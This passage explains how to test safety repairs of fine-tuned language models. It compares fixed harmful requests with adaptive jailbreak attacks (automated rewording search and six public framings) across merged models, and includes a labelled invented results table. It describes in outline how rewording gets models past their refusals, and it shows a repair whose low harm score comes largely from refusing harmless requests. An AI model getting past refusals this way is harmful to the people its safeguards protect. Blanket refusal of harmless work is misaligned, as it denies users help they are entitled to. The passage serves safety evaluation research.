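Most of the safety scores for repaired models come from sending each harmful request once, in fixed wording. Real attackers can keep rewording a request until the model complies. Djuhera and colleagues excluded such attacks because they wanted to study the damage from ordinary fine-tuning. That is reasonable for their question, but it leaves open how well the repaired models would resist attackers in real use.

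Ma and colleagues published SkillSafe-Bench in August 2026 to compare the two kinds of test. They added skills to aligned models but did not test adding safety vectors back to damaged models. Their results are therefore evidence about how to measure safety and don't show whether RESTA or a chat vector would resist attacks.

One study added either of two task vectors to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. One vector came from mathematics training and the other from a public copy of the model that had lost its refusals. Using four merging methods and five coefficients from 0.2 to 1 gave 120 merged models, each tested on GSM8K and on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. The choice of merging method hardly affected attack success rates, which differed by at most 3.5 points across the four methods for a given model, vector and coefficient.

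On these fixed requests, adding the mathematics vector lowered the attack success rate from 20% to 8–18% in Qwen and from 17% to 6–8% in Llama, but raised it from 48% to 50–67% in Mistral. Adding the vector from the refusal-free copy raised the rate to as much as 61% in Qwen, 55% in Llama and 65% in Mistral.

The apparent safety gain from mathematics came mostly from a change in how the models answered requests for copyrighted text, combined with an error in scoring those answers. The two judges counted 21% of the answers as successful attacks, but HarmBench's official check for word-for-word copying flagged none of them.

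Ma and colleagues then chose 50 requests at random and used an automated search to adapt the wording to each model. The table gives attack success rates on these requests with the fixed wording and with the adapted wording.

| Coefficient of mathematics vector | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, adaptive | Llama, fixed | Llama, adaptive | Mistral, fixed | Mistral, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24% | 48% | 20% | 22% | 50% | 50% |
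| 0.2 | 24% | 38% | 8% | 6% | 54% | 58% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 28% | 6% | 12% | 64% | 54% |
| 1.0 | 12% | 36% | 4% | 10% | 58% | 56% |

At the two higher coefficients, Qwen and Llama looked about equally safe with fixed wording. Under attack, the unsafe response rates of Qwen's three mathematics merges rose from 10–24% to 28–38%, while Llama's stayed at or below 12%. Each rate is uncertain by more than ten points because there were only 50 requests, but the request-by-request comparison is more convincing. At a coefficient of 0.6, eight requests that Qwen had handled safely succeeded under attack, and none changed in the other direction. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split this one-sided would occur less than 1% of the time.

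The original Qwen model had an even higher rate under attack, 48%, so adding the mathematics vector did not create Qwen's weakness. A tester who examined only the merged models could easily blame the merge. Likewise, a repair can restore all of the original model's refusals and still leave a model that is easy to attack.

A second attack, which tried six public ways of framing each request, gave the same ranking but higher success rates: 66% to 76% against Qwen's mathematics merges and 22% to 24% against Llama's. Ma and colleagues also used this attack on three other aligned models, each with the mathematics vector added at 0.6.

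| Model with mathematics vector | Fixed requests | Six framings | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14% | 70% | 10% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 60% | 4% |
| Phi-4-mini | 14% | 14% | 32% |

Gemma was the safest of the six models on fixed requests, but the framings worked on it 60% of the time. Phi-4-mini resisted the framings but not the search. Ma and colleagues caution against using the search to rank these three models, because it had a small budget and failed more often on some model families than on others. So a low success rate under one attack may mean only that the attack suited that model poorly.

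The same mistake can make a repair look better than it is. Using a variant of SafeMERGE, Ma and colleagues merged the refusal-free copy into Qwen but left out its changes to the layers that most affected refusals. The search succeeded on 24% of requests, half the original model's 48%. But the six framings succeeded on 74%, close to the original model's 76%. A tester should therefore use at least two different kinds of attack and run each on the original model as well.

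### Reading a table of results

The results in this table are invented. Suppose a team fine-tuned an aligned model for a specialist task and then tried three repairs. The team tested each model with 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, and all the answers were readable and in the user's language.

| Model (invented results) | Harmful answers, fixed requests | Harmful answers, adaptive attack | Harmless requests refused | Task accuracy | MMLU |
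|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original aligned model | 4% | 20% | 8% | 50% | 68% |
| Fine-tuned model | 30% | 55% | 4% | 70% | 67% |
| Repair A | 6% | 24% | 9% | 68% | 67% |
| Repair B | 1% | 8% | 41% | 66% | 66% |
| Repair C | 4% | 21% | 8% | 51% | 68% |

B scores best on the fixed harmful requests and A scores worst, but B also refuses 41% of the harmless requests, five times as many as the original model. Much of B's apparent safety is general refusal, and its resistance to attack may have the same cause. The task accuracy of 66% is consistent with this, because the task questions may contain nothing that sounds dangerous.

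C almost exactly matches the original model on safety, over-refusal and MMLU, but it kept only (51 − 50) / (70 − 50), or 5%, of the task accuracy gained from fine-tuning. The repair nearly undid the training, much as RESTA did with several of the models that Djuhera and colleagues tested. The team could get the same result by going back to the original model.

A is the real repair, because it recovered (30 − 6) / (30 − 4), or 92%, of the lost safety on fixed requests and 89% under attack, kept 90% of the task gain, and barely changed the refusal rate for harmless requests. Its 6% unsafety score means 12 harmful answers, compared with 8 from the original model, and that difference could be chance. The team should read those 12 answers before releasing A. If most of them concern one subject that the original model refused to help with, the repair has left a gap in that subject that the average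 does not show.
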